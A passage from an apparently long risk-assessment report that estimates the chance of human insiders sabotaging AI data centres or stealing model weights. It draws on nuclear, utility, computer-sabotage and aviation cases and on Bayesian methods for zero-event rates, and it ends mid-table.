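The same problem affects the statement that insiders were behind all the known nuclear thefts. A security manager needs to know how likely an insider is to steal, but the statement gives only the share of thefts that involved insiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 people had access to weapons-usable material for 20 years and that insiders committed all 20 thefts in that time. The average chance of an insider stealing in a given year would be 1 in 200,000, and a site with 1,000 such people would face a yearly theft probability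 of about 0.5 percent.

Bunn and Sagan accept that serious insider cases may well be rare. They wrote their guide to teach managers rather than to calculate a rate, so it was reasonable to select failures. One theft by a trusted employee refutes the belief that trusted employees never steal, and the vodka incident at Koeberg is a useful lesson even if Wilkinson was unusual. Selected cases are weaker support for their further claim that most nuclear organisations underestimate the insider threat, because judging that claim requires some idea of the threat's true scale.

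The successes are also hard to interpret. Sagan credits strict screening programmes for the small number of serious insider cases in the US nuclear industry. He may be right, but the number would also be small if hardly anyone had wanted to attack a plant. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare similar sites with and without screening, or at least have records of the people whom screening turned away and what they did next.

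### Reasons for a lower estimate

The political scientists Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Dæhli searched terrorists' writings for interest in nuclear insiders and compiled a list of attacks and plots from 1960 to 2013. According to Crenshaw's (2017) summary in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, they found three insider attacks, of which only the one at Koeberg was both confirmed and serious. Jihadist groups rarely mentioned nuclear facilities and hardly ever discussed recruiting someone inside one. Hegghammer told the Academy's panel that even if they had missed some cases, there had been at most a handful, out of more than 100,000 terrorist incidents over several decades.

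Their explanation is that recruiting insiders is difficult. Terrorist groups expect to be under close surveillance, which makes it hard to place a member inside a plant or recruit someone who already works there. An employee who volunteers, as Wilkinson did for the ANC, makes this easier, but Hegghammer presumes that volunteers are too rare for planners to count on. Groups also have easier targets. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, explored nuclear weapons and recruited people to help, but gave up because it was too hard.

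This evidence should lower estimates of the risk of physical attacks on AI data centres by terrorist groups. It is much less relevant to theft of model weights, where the most worrying recruiter is a foreign state. An intelligence service has trained recruiters, money and patience, and its leaders need not fear arrest by the local police. The low number may also be due to strong security at nuclear plants. If groups avoid nuclear insiders because recruitment seems hopeless, the finding does not apply to a company that is easier to infiltrate. Hegghammer himself considers the insider threat "real and growing", because online propaganda can radicalise employees after a plant has hired them.

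A second reason for a lower estimate is that many saboteurs seem to want attention rather than a catastrophe. Bunn and Sagan think that many incidents, including Koeberg and San Onofre, were meant as a message to management. That fits the layoff dispute at San Onofre but not Koeberg, where the ANC was attacking a government and its suspected nuclear weapons programme. Still, Wilkinson timed the Koeberg bombs for when the plant would be deserted, and a senior executive there later said that the managers had never expected the ANC to attack once nuclear fuel was in place. At Doel, the saboteur damaged the non-nuclear part of the plant. A ByteDance intern allegedly disrupted a training project over the allocation of resources, a workplace grievance similar to the one at San Onofre.

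An assessor should therefore not assume that every angry employee who breaks something is close to committing mass murder. Someone who wants to embarrass a manager usually has no wish to harm the neighbours, and a more destructive act would defeat the purpose. But intentions do not reliably limit the damage. Crenshaw warns that an attack planned as a demonstration could accidentally become a catastrophe. If the prevailing account of Ivins is right, this happened with the anthrax letters, which he sent to frighten people and which killed five.

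### Incidents per reactor-year

The usual unit of exposure for nuclear power is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Exposure figures are good because governments know when each reactor ran. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported more than 15,000 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2013 and more than 16,000 by the end of 2015. The number of incidents is harder to establish and depends heavily on what counts as an incident.

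The broadest count comes from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study cited by Bunn and Sagan. It identified 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 operating reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. The country had between 55 and 71 operable reactors in those years, according to the US Energy Information Administration, or about 450 reactor-years.

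A worldwide database by Gary Ackerman and James Halverson contains 80 intrusions and attempted intrusions at nuclear facilities from 1961 to 2015. Crenshaw reports that insiders were involved in a quarter of them, or about 20. The researchers rated roughly half of the 80 cases as a higher threat, and insiders were involved in close to half of those. Nearly all the insider cases must therefore have had the higher-threat rating.

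| What counts as an incident | Period | Insider cases | Reactor-years | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly deliberate damage, United States | 1974–80 | Up to 32 | 450 | 1 in 14 |
| Intrusion or attempt, worldwide | 1961–2015 | About 20 | 16,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Confirmed serious attack involving terrorists, worldwide | 1960–2013 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

The highest rate is about a thousand times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the definitions, since the first row includes a cut wire at a building site and the last includes only bombings. The closest nuclear equivalent to a catastrophic attack on an AI facility would be an insider attack that released a dangerous amount of radiation. None of the three rows measures such attacks, and none of the three plant cases described here involved such a release.

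The rates are rough for other reasons too. The American count includes construction sites, which add incidents but no reactor-years, so 1 in 14 is too high for operating plants. The database covers research reactors and other nuclear facilities as well as power plants, so its true exposure is larger than 16,000 reactor-years and its true rate is lower. The single case in the last row is Koeberg, which had not started operating, so Hegghammer and Dæhli found no confirmed serious insider attack by terrorists on a working power reactor. Doel 4 falls outside their period and has no known link to terrorism, but a count of all costly insider sabotage at working reactors would include it.

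No complete count of security incidents at nuclear facilities exists. Nuclear operators around the world routinely share accident reports, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan found no comparable sharing for security incidents. Sagan says good unclassified information about such incidents is usually lacking, and Hegghammer called the data available to researchers "very patchy". The gaps are probably largest for minor damage and foiled plots, which a company can handle quietly. They are probably smallest for sabotage that stops a reactor, because the grid operator, the regulator and local newspapers notice when a large power station goes offline.

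Theft is much easier to miss. Bunn says that only a few of the roughly twenty known cases of stolen uranium or plutonium came to anyone's attention before the police or customs seized the material. There were probably other thefts that nobody discovered. Stealing uranium at least leaves a shortfall that a careful inventory might reveal, whereas copying model weights leaves the originals in place. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to the destruction of AI facilities than to the theft of models, and any count of known thefts is a minimum.

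## Evidence from utilities, company networks and aviation

Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories have had so few insider attacks that one disputed case can change the overall conclusions. Company computer networks have had many more, and researchers have compared dozens of them. Airline pilots have rarely deliberately crashed their planes, but investigators spend months on every such crash and publish their findings.

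### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Vitek Boden worked for the contractor that installed radio-linked controls for the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, a coastal district of Queensland, Australia. He resigned in December 1999 after a falling-out, then applied to the local council for a job and was rejected. Over a few months in early 2000, he sent false commands to the pumping stations, stopping pumps and preventing alarms from reaching the control centre. MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, puts the spill at 800,000 litres of raw sewage, which reached parks, rivers and a hotel and harmed marine life.

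Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) classes this as an insider attack, although Boden never worked for the council and had left the contractor before the attacks. A definition limited to current staff would exclude one of the best-known insider attacks on a utility.

The controls were new, so the people running the system reasonably looked for technical faults first. An engineer monitoring the radio traffic later concluded that someone was sending the commands on purpose. At one point Boden shut an investigator out of the network, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Police stopped Boden's car in April 2000 and found a computer and radio equipment inside, and he later received a two-year prison sentence. The case is unusually well documented, and Abrams and Weiss could draw on court records for *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*.

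Few other utilities have left such a record. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) notes that there was then no comprehensive public compilation of malicious incidents in the sector. Some water companies may have suffered an attack like Boden's and attributed it to faulty pumps. Large training runs also fail for many innocent reasons, so an AI company could make the same mistake.

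### Forty-nine saboteurs

The most cited research on insider sabotage comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 American incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider used computer systems to harm an organisation or someone in it. The researchers found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. For each case, they read the investigative records, interviewed people involved where they could, and answered several hundred questions about the insider and the attack.

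Most of the saboteurs were technical staff with a grudge. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of cases, and a specific event or series of events set off 92 percent of the attacks. The most common trigger was losing their job. By the time of the attack, 59 percent of the insiders had left the organisation. Of those, 48 percent had been fired, 38 percent had resigned and 7 percent had been laid off.

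Keeney and colleagues give no typical delay between dismissal and attack, and their examples vary widely. One employee defaced his company's website on the day he learned he would be suspended. A laid-off developer attacked after three weeks and again about six weeks later. A related set of cases, in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2006), includes hidden code designed to disrupt a business six months after its writer lost the job. A company that watches its systems closely for only a week after a dismissal would miss all but the first of these attacks.

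In 26 percent of cases, the insider had left the job but nobody had disabled their access. In another 31 percent, the employer had disabled the insider's access, but they got in anyway, often through a colleague's account or one created in advance. Revoking access on the last day is therefore necessary, but a system administrator who expects to be fired can set up another way in beforehand.

The "critical infrastructure" sample is narrow. Sixty-three percent of the organisations were in information and telecommunications, and none was in energy, water or transport. The damage was usually modest, with 42 percent of the organisations losing $20,000 or less and only 2 percent losing more than $10 million. Estimating the rate of catastrophic attacks from the number of such incidents would therefore greatly overestimate the risk.

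The finding about revenge is partly a result of Keeney and colleagues leaving out insiders who mainly wanted money or information. Cappelli and colleagues analysed 44 cases of insider fraud and found that only three of the culprits were former employees and very few held a grudge. Outsiders had approached some of them and paid them to alter records. Someone assessing the risk of model weights being stolen should probably give the fraud cases more weight than the sabotage cases, since stolen weights are worth money and a buyer may well approach an insider.

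### Where the 97 percent comes from

Security companies often repeat that 97 percent of insiders had shown concerning behaviour before they attacked. Veriato, which sells employee-monitoring software, quotes a version from an infographic by the consultancy Deloitte. In that version, "Stanford University" found that in 97 percent of insider cases a supervisor had flagged the employee's behaviour and the organisation had failed to follow up.

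The Carnegie Mellon research covered only sabotage. In the 2005 study, 80 percent of the saboteurs had shown warning signs beforehand, such as lateness, arguments with colleagues or poor work. People at work had noticed in 97 percent of those cases, or about 38 of all 49 saboteurs (78 percent).

The familiar version seems to come from *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), which reports that 97 percent of the saboteurs had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers. That figure covers only 30 of the 49 cases, chosen because their files contained enough information for a detailed model of how sabotage develops.

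This choice probably raised the figure, because a more detailed file is more likely to mention that someone quarrelled with the boss. Ninety-seven percent of 30 is 29 people. If both studies counted behaviour in the same way, only about 9 of the 19 saboteurs left out, or roughly half, had a record of it. Moore and colleagues warn that findings from this kind of comparison cannot be generalised with any confidence to a larger population of cases.

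The claim that employers failed to follow up is also doubtful. Moore and colleagues say that organisations ignored warning signs, but in the 2005 study, the behaviour had already led to consequences in 74 percent of the cases where someone noticed it. Some of those consequences may have made an attack more likely. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) concluded that escalating conflict with management, including disciplinary sanctions, was a major trigger of attacks.

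### Why the warning signs predict so little

A manager needs to know what share of badly behaved employees become saboteurs. The 97 percent, even if exactly right, is instead the share of saboteurs who had behaved badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of companies employs a million people and 100 of them commit sabotage. Ninety-seven of the 100 had shown concerning behaviour, but so had one in five of the other employees, since plenty of loyal people are sometimes late or quarrel with a colleague.

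| | Concerning behaviour | No concerning behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Other employees | 199,980 | 799,920 | 999,900 |
| Total | 200,077 | 799,923 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 200,077 employees with concerning behaviour, 97 are saboteurs, or about 1 in 2,060. That is about five times the rate among all employees, which is 1 in 10,000, but a manager who accused everyone with concerning behaviour would still be wrong 99.95 percent of the time.

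The result depends heavily on how many innocent employees show the same behaviour. If 2 percent of them did, instead of 20, the chance would rise to about 1 in 207. A rare and specific sign, such as an administrator secretly creating an extra account, is therefore much more useful than a common one. Moore and colleagues' list includes mood swings, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code, which a fair number of innocent software engineers would also show.

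None of these studies measured how common the behaviour was among employees who did nothing wrong. Like Bunn and Sagan, the researchers started from known failures. In 2006, Band and colleagues called for data on people who have the risk factors but never offend.

By 2021, the Carnegie Mellon collection had grown to more than 3,000 incidents, according to Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), but it contains only incidents in which the perpetrator was convicted or found liable. It therefore provides no more information about innocent people than the earlier 49 cases did.

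The figure also doesn't apply to other crimes. Security Magazine reports that in banking and finance, only 27 percent of insiders had drawn attention for their behaviour beforehand and 19 percent seemed disgruntled. An AI company that relied on spotting unhappy employees would have a better chance of preventing sabotage than theft.

A manager still has reason to respond to an angry engineer. A conversation takes little effort and may help even if the engineer was never going to attack anything. Checking for unusual accounts before a dismissal is also easy. The weak link between behaviour and sabotage matters when the response is expensive or unfair, such as firing someone, and when an assessor tries to turn a count of "concerning" employees into a probability of attack.

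### A conviction in 2025

In March 2025, a federal jury in Cleveland convicted Davis Lu, a software developer, of damaging computers at his employer, the manufacturer Eaton. Lu had worked there since 2007. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he planted code that crashed servers and kept colleagues from logging in. He also prepared code that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. Eaton put him on leave and disabled his account in September 2019, and thousands of employees around the world lost access. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

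Lu's case closely fits the pattern in the older study, whose last cases were seventeen years earlier. Ritchey's *The Danger Within* (2017) also mentions a Citibank employee in Texas, responsible for IT systems, who attacked after his supervisor spoke to him about his performance. But Lu's case shows a weakness in the usual advice, because disabling his account triggered the worst of the damage. An AI company that dismisses someone with deep access to its training systems needs to look first for preparations that disabling the account would trigger.

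Five and a half years passed between the attack and the verdict, much longer than in any of the AI cases. A database that includes only convictions would have had no entry for Lu until 2025.

### The offer to a Tesla employee, 2020

In most public insider cases, the insider initiates the attack, but outsiders also try to recruit employees. In the summer of 2020, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada to recruit a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's battery factory near Reno. He took the employee on outings and eventually offered him $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. Kriuchkov's associates planned to steal data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid.

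The employee told Tesla, which informed the FBI, and agents recorded later meetings. They arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles in August 2020. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in May 2021 a judge sentenced him to time served, about nine months, to be followed by deportation.

This was a near miss, an attempt that could have led to serious harm but did not. It is useful to an assessor because it shows how much an attacker might offer an insider. RAND's third level of attacker, which includes insiders, has a budget of up to $1 million for a whole operation, and this group was ready to promise that much to one person. Training a frontier model costs far more than $1 million, so a criminal group or a foreign state could plausibly offer more for its weights than this group offered for a car company's data.

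The case became public because the employee refused and reported the offer. According to the FBI's complaint, Kriuchkov told the employee that his group had used insiders at other companies and that one of them still worked for the victim company more than three years later. He was trying to recruit the employee, so the claim deserves little trust, but nothing in the public record rules it out.

One reported refusal doesn't show that employees usually refuse, because the number of offers made is unknown. An AI company could learn more from its own staff by making it easy to report an approach and counting the reports each year, though the count would leave out everyone who accepted.

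### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because the door had been strengthened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

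The crash shocked people as something almost unimaginable, but there had been at least five similar cases:

| Year | Flight | Deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Japan Air Lines 350 | 24 | Captain had a mental illness; act not disputed |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc 630 | 44 | Official finding of a deliberate crash, disputed by the pilots' union |
| 1997 | SilkAir 185 | 104 | Deliberate according to US investigators; Indonesia's reached no conclusion |
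| 1999 | EgyptAir 990 | 217 | Attributed by US investigators to the relief co-pilot; Egypt blamed a mechanical fault |
| 2013 | LAM Mozambique 470 | 33 | Investigators found that the captain crashed it on purpose |

In Mozambique, the captain had also locked his colleague out, less than sixteen months before Lubitz did.

If all five crashes were deliberate, there was one about every six years between 1982 and 2013. If the three disputed crashes count as half a case each, there was one about every nine years. Airlines made hundreds of millions of flights in that time, so a passenger could sensibly ignore the danger, but a regulator responsible for all those flights could expect another deliberate crash within a decade or so. Similarly, if the number of AI facilities and employees keeps growing, the risk of an insider attack could be negligible at any one site but substantial across the industry.

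Part of the problem was an assumption about how pilots fail. Aviation medicine traditionally tolerates a chance of up to about 1 percent a year that a pilot will suddenly become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. This reasoning works for heart attacks, but it treats the second pilot as an independent safeguard, and an insider can wait to act until the other pilot has left the cockpit.

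Lubitz had interrupted his training in 2008 because of depression, and the airline's doctors knew about it. In the months before the crash he saw several other doctors, one of whom recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. He hid this from his employer. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his career, and they noted that German doctors had no clear guidance on when public safety outweighs a patient's privacy. Warning signs played a different role here than in the sabotage studies, because the people who had specific and serious information about Lubitz could not ground him. Even so, very few pilots with depression would harm anyone, and harsher rules might lead more of them to hide it.

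### The rule of two in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would come in. American airlines already did this, and many European ones adopted it within days.

In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it had not made flights safer and had created new risks. The cockpit door had to open more often and for longer, which gave a hijacker a better chance, and more people had routine access to the cockpit. A flight attendant might also be unable to stop a determined pilot. European rules now put more emphasis on psychological assessment before pilots start work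 and on support programmes for them.

The airlines may have been right, but they couldn't have known it from the accident record. Such crashes happen once every six to nine years worldwide, so a couple of years without one was the most likely outcome under the rule, whether or not it worked. The airlines had to base their decision on reasoning about how the rule would affect other dangers.

After Doel 4 was sabotaged, its operator drew the opposite lesson and stopped letting people enter the most sensitive areas alone. Both decisions can make sense, because a second worker can be present in a turbine hall without anyone having to open a door that keeps attackers out. For an AI company, requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights looks more like the Doel 4 case, as long as the second person understands what they are approving and the rule does not give more people access.

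### Motive, access and detection compared

Many of the saboteurs across these sectors had workplace grievances, including Boden, Lu and most of the people in the 2005 study. Grievances are also the suspected motive at San Onofre and in the ByteDance case. Wilkinson, however, bombed Koeberg for a political cause, and Band and colleagues describe a man who disabled a system that supplied callers' addresses to emergency services because he hoped to impress his new supervisor by repairing it. Money matters more in fraud, in the offer to the Tesla employee and in the theft of uranium near Moscow. This suggests that assessments of AI facilities should look for resentment among staff when estimating the risk of sabotage, and for potential buyers when estimating the risk of theft.

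The largest difference is in access. The known and suspected attackers at nuclear plants and in the anthrax case still worked there or had a reason to be on the site, whereas most of the computer saboteurs had left their jobs. Someone who wants to damage a turbine usually has to stand near it, but a former administrator can attack a network from home. Former employees can sometimes get physical access too. In 1987, a man whom USAir had fired used his old airline credentials to carry a gun past airport security and brought down Pacific Southwest Airlines flight 1771, killing all 43 people on board. But this is easier to prevent than a login through a forgotten account, because guards can collect badges and learn to recognise people. Counting only current employees is therefore a reasonable start when assessing the risk that someone destroys a data centre, but a poor one for tampering with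 training, which former employees may be able to do remotely.

People usually notice sabotage because of the damage it causes, such as a seized turbine or a crashed server. Keeney and colleagues report that people outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71 percent of the incidents they studied. Spies are harder to notice. Band and colleagues compared saboteurs with nine spies and found that organisations usually identified a spy only after learning of suspicious activities elsewhere. One of the nine, Leandro Aragoncillo, spent at least seven months searching an FBI system for material on the Philippines and took 101 classified documents. The system logged his searches, but nobody reviewed them during that time. An AI company that logs every access to its model weights could miss a spy in the same way if nobody read the logs.

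Computer logs make it easier to identify the attacker afterwards. They helped to do so in 70 percent of the incidents in the 2005 study, while the saboteur at Doel 4 remains unknown. However, this comparison overstates the advantage of computer systems, because a study of insiders' backgrounds and motives can include only incidents whose culprit is known. The collection that Gardner and colleagues describe also requires a conviction or a finding of liability. That requirement would exclude Koeberg, San Onofre, Doel 4, the anthrax letters and Germanwings, so a rate based on such a collection would leave out some of the most serious insider attacks on record.

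## Setting a starting rate from zero cases and from analogues

An assessor can set a starting rate by combining the AI record, which contains no catastrophic insider attack, with the attacks recorded in other industries. The estimate will be rough, but later evidence can raise or lower it by a definite amount.

One common way to avoid calculating a starting rate is to say that an insider attack on an AI facility has never happened, which amounts to a rate of zero. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of sudden power losses on the British electricity grid, deals with the same problem. Some wind farms had no failures in the four years of records. Dividing zero failures by four years gives a rate of zero, and a source with that rate drops out of every later calculation, however much power the grid would lose if it failed. Later evidence can't raise an estimate of zero either,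 because updating multiplies the earlier probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero.

Saying that an attack "is bound to happen" is not useful without a time frame, because any event with a constant rate above zero will happen eventually. Across 20 sites, a yearly rate of 0.07 percent per site gives about a 7 percent chance of at least one attack in five years, while a rate of 0.83 percent gives about 57 percent. A company would prepare differently for these two risks, even though someone could call an attack inevitable in both cases.

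### The rule of three

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 AI data centres have each operated for three years, 60 facility-years in total, and that no insider has destroyed one. Assume also that the public would have heard of any such attack. The second assumption is reasonable for a burnt-out building but much less so for a copied file, and allowing for attacks that stayed hidden would raise all the figures below.

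A record with no attacks is stronger evidence against high attack rates than against low ones. If each facility had a 1 percent chance of an attack per year, the probability of no attacks in 60 facility-years would be 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. With a 5 percent chance per year, it would be just under 5 percent.

The general version takes two steps. If the yearly probability is p, the probability of no attack in n facility-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound on the rate is therefore:

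> upper 95% bound ≈ 3 / n

For 60 facility-years, the bound is 5 percent a year. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a particular serious complication during an operation.

The rule assumes that the facility-years are alike and independent. Twenty sites owned by one company share a hiring process and often the same administrators, so their 60 facility-years without an attack are weaker evidence than 60 from unrelated sites.

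The bound is the highest rate that is still plausible given the record, not the most sensible guess. Using it as a guess causes trouble in further calculations. Quigley, Revie and Dawson warn in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. For example, 60 facility-years with neither destruction nor theft of weights give a bound of 5 percent for each event, and adding them gives 10 percent. But the bound for the two together is still 5 percent, because the same 60 years contain no event of either kind.

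A cautious input can make the final answer less cautious. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on the test's false-alarm rate, but the test had no earlier false alarms from which to estimate it. Using the rule of three's upper bound for that rate gave a probability of illness of about 2 percent, while using a best estimate gave about 5 percent, because assuming more false alarms made the disease look less likely. A security team that uses an upper bound for a monitoring system's false-alarm rate would underrate its alerts in the same way.

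### From a bound to an estimate

To get a best estimate, an assessor needs to say which attack rates seemed plausible before the 60 years without an attack. The usual tool is the gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part describes how many attacks to expect if they occur independently at a steady rate. The gamma part is a curve showing how plausible the assessor finds each rate. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the curve's shape, as if the assessor had already seen *a* attacks in *b* facility-years.

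The model is popular because updating it takes only addition. The prior plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and the probability of seeing k attacks in T facility-years is proportional to λ^k e^(−Tλ). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+T)λ), which is the same kind of curve with the real attacks added to a and the real exposure added to b. Its mean is:

> estimated rate = (a + events) / (b + exposure)

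An assessor might start with a prior equivalent to one attack in 1,000 facility-years, or 0.1 percent per year. After 60 more facility-years without an attack, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,060, or 0.094 percent. The grid study uses this method, with a separate prior for each of six technologies. Its estimate for a cable to France depends almost entirely on the cable's 53 recorded failures. A wind farm with no recorded failures still gets a rate above zero, because that estimate comes mostly from the prior.

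Choosing a and b is the hard part, and two standard choices try to avoid using any knowledge of the subject. One, proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, treats every possible probability as equally likely at the start. For yes-or-no trials, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so after N trials without an event, the chance of one in the next trial is 1/(N + 2). For 60 facility-years, that is 1.6 percent. The matching choice in the gamma-Poisson model, a = 1 and b = 0, gives 1/60, or 1.7 percent.

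The estimate from Laplace's rule depends on the length of each trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11 in 21. They have the same data but different priors. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of one half, and the second gave it 1 in 11. Sevilla and Erdil instead treat time as continuous, which makes the chance of another quiet decade one half whether time is measured in days or years.

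Harold Jeffreys, a twentieth-century statistician and geophysicist, raised another objection, that treating all rates as equally likely implies a strong opinion about waiting times. Someone who considers every yearly rate between 0 and 10 percent equally likely also assumes a 50 percent chance that the average wait for an attack is between 10 and 20 years, and only a 10 percent chance that it is longer than a century. Jeffreys wanted a prior that leads to the same conclusions whichever quantity the assessor starts from. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends this prior for counting meteors and explains that for Poisson events it means setting a to one half. With b at zero, 60 quiet facility-years give a rate of 0.5/60, or 0.83 percent per facility-year.

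Quigley and colleagues offer a shortcut of 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. The same quiet record therefore gives a range of answers:

| Method | Yearly rate after 60 quiet facility-years |
|---|---|
| Events divided by exposure | 0 |
| Quigley and colleagues' shortcut | 0.67% |
| Jeffreys mean | 0.83% |
| Laplace mean | 1.7% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 5% |

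With zero events, the Laplace estimate is always twice the Jeffreys estimate, no matter how many quiet years accumulate, because the first divides 1 by the exposure and the second divides 0.5 by it. Winkler and colleagues conclude that so-called noninformative priors are not really noninformative in such cases, and that assessors should use what they know.

The standard priors probably start too high for insider attacks. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. It would also have given a 50 percent chance in 2003 that the Gherkin, a newly finished London tower, would collapse within a year, though its builders and tenants knew the risk was much lower. The essay proposes adding a number M to the rule's denominator, so that the chance in the first year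 is about 1 in M, and choosing M from comparable cases. Comparable cases for an AI facility have to come from other industries.

### Adding an analogue

Suppose that an older industry has had 10 comparable attacks in 20,000 facility-years, a rate of 0.05 percent. These numbers are invented too. Counting them in full would treat the older industry's sites as if they were AI facilities, and leaving them out would waste the only attacks on record. The compromise is to multiply both the attacks and the exposure by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. Starting from Jeffreys' half an attack, the estimate becomes:

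> estimated rate = (0.5 + 10w) / (60 + 20,000w)

| Weight | Facility-years borrowed | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.64% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.05% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 cuts the estimate more than elevenfold, although nothing has changed at any AI facility. The weight is a judgement, and here it matters more than the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys. Even a weight of 0.01 adds 200 facility-years to a real record of 60, so most of the evidence in the estimate then comes from the other industry.

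Medical statisticians use the same device, which they call a power prior, when they have a large trial in adults and a small one in children. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) identifies 218 methods of using evidence from one group of patients to learn about another, and power priors are one family of these. Of the 184 Bayesian methods, 164 adjust the weight given to the borrowed evidence according to how well the two sets of results agree, and 20 fix it in advance.

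Automatic adjustment can hardly work for AI facilities yet. If their true rate equalled the analogue's 0.05 percent, the probability of 60 facility-years with no cases would be 97 percent. If the true rate were ten times higher, the probability would still be 74 percent. Both rates fit the record, so no one can tell from it whether the analogue is a good match. Someone has to choose the weight and justify it, much as drug regulators, in their guidelines, ask companies to justify why adults and children should respond to a treatment in similar ways.

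*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) derives a formula for the best weight. For a single rate it is 1/(1 + 2ND), where N is the analogue's exposure and D measures how far its yearly outcomes differ statistically from those of the target. In the example, a weight of 0.1 is about right if the true rate at AI facilities is a little more than twice the analogue's, and 0.01 if it is about eight times as high. Reznik's results assume much more data than ten attacks, so these figures are only a rough guide. The formula also requires the rate that the assessor is trying to find, but it is easier to discuss how many times higher the AI rate could plausibly be than what w should be.

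Reznik also shows that any mismatch limits how much an analogue can improve the estimate, however long its record. If the older industry had 200,000 facility-years at the same rate and AI facilities were eight times as exposed, the best weight would fall to about 0.001, and the borrowed experience would stay at about 200 facility-years. Giving a large, poorly matched record full weight can be worse than using no analogue. If the true AI rate were 0.4 percent, full weight would give an estimate eight times too low, while ignoring the analogue would give one about twice too high.

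### The reference class problem

The assessor has to choose an analogue before deciding how much weight to give it. A data centre in Virginia is also an industrial site with its own power supply, a building full of expensive goods and a possible target for foreign governments. Each of these categories has a different history of insider attacks. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Even within the nuclear industry, incident rates differ about a thousandfold depending on what counts as an incident.

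The reference class problem remains even if an assessor calls the estimate a degree of belief. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those not based on frequencies. An assessor who reports a personal belief must still decide which past cases should shape it.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, though they cannot solve it for one individual. A car insurer with a million customers can group them by age, then by postcode, and see which grouping predicts accidents better. There are too few AI facilities, and none has had a catastrophic attack, so nobody can run that test on them.

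A narrow reference class resembles the target more closely but contains few cases. For example, "reactors attacked by their own contractors for political reasons" would contain little besides Koeberg. Most of the cases in a wide class are irrelevant, though there are plenty of them. It is sensible to calculate the rate with two or three classes and report all the results, because the spread shows how much the answer depends on the choice of class.

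The formula needs a measure of exposure as well as a count of attacks, so some reference classes can't be used. Researchers learned a lot about motives from the 49 computer saboteurs in the Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon study, but nobody knows how many company-years of exposure those cases came from. Nuclear power and aviation had fewer attacks but are more useful for setting a starting rate, because the numbers of reactors and flights are known.

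### Defending a weight

A weight is easier to defend when the assessor compares the two settings feature by feature. The table does this for AI facilities and nuclear plants. For theft, it uses the theft of nuclear material as the comparison.

| Feature | Destroying a data centre | Stealing model weights |
|---|---|---|
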